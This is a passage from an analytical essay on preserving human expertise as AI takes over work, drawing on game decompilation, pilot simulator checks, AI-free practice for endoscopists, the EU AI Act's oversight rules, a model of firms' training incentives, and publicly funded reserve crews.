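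Video-game decompilation has gone differently. Companies usually sell games as machine instructions that people can hardly read, and hobbyists reconstruct readable code that does the same thing. They do it to fix games, move them to new devices, find glitches or see how they work. A moderately sized game used to take a team years. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that the website decomp.dev, created in 2024, showed each project's progress as a bar to keep volunteers motivated.

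On 15 October 2026, the site's founder, who goes by Encounter, announced its closure, writing that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Encounter said people were copying unfinished projects, having AI complete them and giving almost nothing back to the volunteers. The progress bars had become "a hollow numbers game" that anyone could win by paying for enough AI. Encounter did not blame AI itself, which could greatly speed up the work when people guided and checked it. Encounter saw decompilation mainly as research, and complained that people now use the word for any quick copy that runs on a PC (VGC, 2026, *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*). *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some other decompilation communities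 have also given up.

The purpose of the two hobbies explains much of the difference. People play chess for the sake of choosing the moves, so a player who lets a program choose them defeats the purpose of playing. A decompiled game is useful no matter who decompiled it, and once AI has done the work, nobody has to do it again. Chess sites can also ban AI and catch many of the people who use it, while decomp.dev could no longer tell which projects people were leading.

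Jazzband, a group of volunteer programmers, was also vulnerable because it let every member change its shared code. Explaining the group's closure, Jannis Leidel said this openness became unsafe when AI-generated contributions arrived in large numbers, because only about one in ten met project standards (quoted in Willison, 2026).

People can still decompile games by hand, so the closure does not show that anyone has lost the skill. But it suggests that a hobby preserves a skill best when people enjoy using it for its own sake and can keep AI out. Bridge design looks more like decompilation, because a town needs the bridge whether or not anyone enjoys designing it. Engineers could hold contests without AI, but they would not learn from a contest how their bridges hold up after twenty winters.

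### Simulator checks for pilots

Airlines require their pilots to practice. Pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, where an examiner can simulate an engine failure or switch off the autopilot without endangering anyone. Airlines can also have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are good.

The cost of keeping pilots in practice is modest. If each pilot spent four of 200 working days a year on training and checks, an airline would need about 2% more pilots, plus simulators. More frequent practice would cost more, but pilots would forget less between sessions. In Tatel and Ackerman's review, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice. If they lost the same share of their remaining gains each month, they would lose 47% between sessions six months apart and 10% between monthly sessions. Experienced pilots probably forget more slowly.

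The content of the checks matters as much as their frequency. In tests by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position, than with flying by hand, and Margondai and colleagues note that automation also lets pilots' minds wander. Compulsory manual flying would therefore mostly protect the skill that holds up better. A better check would take away the map display or show the pilot a false reading, although Casner and colleagues did not test whether such checks work.

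### AI-free practice for doctors

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025) sets out how the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants doctors to prepare for AI. Doctors should be competent at ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and should learn not to rely on it exclusively. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. If performance worsens, they can consider withdrawing it.

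At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each recommendation. But the recommendations were based only on expert agreement, because there were no prospective studies, which follow people forward in time, to assess. The curriculum also includes no recommendation on when trainees should first use AI, which may be the most important question for never-skilling.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to go further by scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and by separately auditing doctors' performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, but warn that professional societies are basing their guidelines on scarce evidence. Kopylov is one of the curriculum's lead authors.

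Switching off a helpful AI is worse for patients. If AI caused the entire 4.2-percentage-point rise in adenoma detection at the US veterans' hospitals, doctors who switched it off for one examination in ten would miss adenomas in about four more patients per thousand. Practising on recorded examinations instead would avoid these misses.

The Polish study is a reason to doubt that time without AI is enough to preserve skill. The doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, it did so even though they worked without it far more than anyone is proposing. One possible explanation is that doctors seldom find out when they miss an adenoma. If they practised on recordings in which experts had already marked the adenomas, they could check their answers at once, so this might work better than unassisted examinations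 as well as being safer.

### Tools that hold back

AI tools can also leave part of the work to their users. The guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment did this, and its users avoided the harm that the open chatbot caused. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists similar rules for workplaces, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, and to commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

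A doctor who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's keeps practising, and the hospital gets a record of how good she is without help. This takes a few minutes per case, which she may resent if the AI is nearly always right. She could also avoid the work by typing a guess and waiting for the AI's answer. Letting people choose when to go without help would probably work badly, since Singh and colleagues cite research by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm.

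A tool can eventually show people its answers and still teach them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers taught four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. The grandmasters' scores on puzzles about those ideas rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, and some of the later puzzles may have been easier. But the grandmasters had to solve those puzzles without help, so they could not just copy the answers.

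### A legal duty to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act takes another approach, requiring high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should understand a system's limits, be able to override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much.

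None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, says the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

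Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that politicians also presented the changes as a way to reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time. The delay is some evidence that competition weakens such duties, but the missing standards were also a real problem.

Even when it applies, Article 14 may do little to preserve skill. It calls for overseers to understand an AI system, but they could do that without being able to do the system's work. Green's review of oversight policies found that people mostly could not carry out the oversight such policies required. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can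 warn a reviewer not to trust its system too much, but her employer decides how much time she has for each case. A law that required reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors would protect their skill more directly.

### When a firm pays to keep people skilled

Where no law applies, a firm has to see some advantage in keeping its workers in practice. Singh and colleagues model this choice over two periods. The AI does better work than the employee, but sometimes it fails and she has to do the job alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through her. Involving her more lowers output now, because she is worse than the AI, but it affects how skilled she will be later:

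change in skill = (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here s is her skill, α is the AI's capability, π is the chance that the AI fails, and h is her involvement, from 0 to 1. The parameters φ and γ set how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill stays level when the part in square brackets is zero, which happens at this level of involvement:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

The table uses the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's illustrations (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3).

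| How often the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep her skill level |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

When the AI is more reliable, she works alone less often, so she has to be involved in almost everything to stay as good as she is. The firm also has less reason to involve her, because it will rarely need her. With the other settings from the same illustration, a firm whose AI now fails 45% of the time would not maintain anyone's skills if it expected the failure rate to fall below about 10%.

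When workers can't change employers, the firm involves its least skilled people most, because they improve fastest and cost less to employ. It trains them only until they are good enough to step in and lets the skills of its best people fade. This might keep a service running, but it is a poor way to preserve expertise.

The pattern can reverse when workers can change employers. If firms in an industry pay similar wages, they can compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. These jobs matter most to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill raises their future pay the most. Firms may therefore involve them most. In the model, a more capable AI also leads firms to involve people more, because workers are assumed to learn more from an AI that is further ahead of them. This assumption seems doubtful for an AI whose work nobody can follow. A more reliable AI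 can raise or lower involvement, and in one illustration involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time.

But a worker can leave and take her skills with her. In one example with two identical firms, one ends up building skill while the other hires from the same pool of workers. The second firm earns 7.73 per worker and the first 7.47. We can infer little about a world with AGI from these figures, because the AI in the example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second. The temptation to let someone else do the training applies much more generally, though.

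AGI would weaken both of the firm's motives. The firm would rarely need people as a fallback, and the chance to gain skill would attract few workers if the labour market no longer rewarded it. The model also assumes that a failure causes only lost output. A failed water supply would do far more harm, but mostly to residents rather than to the company running it, so the company might still train too few people.

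### Making AI's advice worse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse leads to a more drastic proposal, which has two phases according to MIT's summary. First, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, here meaning AI that gives people advice suited to their own circumstances, would let shared knowledge recover above the tipping point. Then a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI's advice would keep people learning. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI discourages so much learning that they end up worse off.

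The cap would hurt people as soon as it took effect. If it lowered an AI's diagnostic accuracy from 99% to 90%, the AI would make 90,000 more mistakes in every million diagnoses. Doctors would catch some of them, but the rest would harm patients, who might not accept that harm for the sake of a future generation's knowledge.

It is uncertain whether worse advice would make people learn more. The recruiters given a deliberately flawed AI read CVs more carefully than those given a good one, which supports the proposal. Singh and colleagues also cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that firms may prefer less reliable AI, because keeping people vigilant becomes too expensive when the AI rarely fails. But radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, so a cap might produce more errors without producing more knowledge. AI also now makes discoveries of its own, which a badly designed cap could slow.

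AI can also leave people something to work out while staying just as accurate, as the guided tutor did. Gentler remedies also help in the model. In it, AI erodes shared knowledge in professions with compulsory training but doesn't wipe it out, and better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, always leave people better off.

### What would survive competition

If only one country capped AI's accuracy, it would have worse medicine and engineering than its neighbours, and its citizens could still use foreign or downloaded models. A cap would therefore need an international agreement, which every country would have a reason to break. AI-free days and rules requiring people to commit to an answer before consulting AI would do less harm, but they still slow down every firm that adopts them. They are more likely to last if a regulator imposes them on all competitors, as regulators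 do with simulator checks for pilots.

A publicly funded reserve would not slow firms down. Fifty engineers who could run a city's waterworks if its AI failed might cost $200,000 each per year, including their simulator. That is $10 million in total, or $10 per resident in a city of a million people. If the AI had a one in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the crew would be worth its cost if it could prevent $10 billion of damage, or $10,000 per resident. Three months without running water could plausibly do that much harm. But after thirty years without a failure, a council looking for savings might cut the crew.

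If people can't keep every skill, they should start with the ones they couldn't manage without during the time it would take to relearn them. These include operating water and electricity supplies, performing emergency surgery, and repairing the software that this work depends on. Screenwriting is a lower priority because people could manage without it for that long, and many would keep writing screenplays anyway. A reserve of skilled people should be able to check the AI's work as well as take over from it.

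Some skills are worth keeping because they make others easier to recover. Someone who knows mathematics and can read a technical drawing has a much better chance of learning bridge design from old files. Teachers and a steady supply of newcomers matter for the same reason. With forty-year careers, a crew of fifty would need only about five recruits every four years. That is too few to justify a school or produce many outstanding engineers, so cities would do better to train their crews together.
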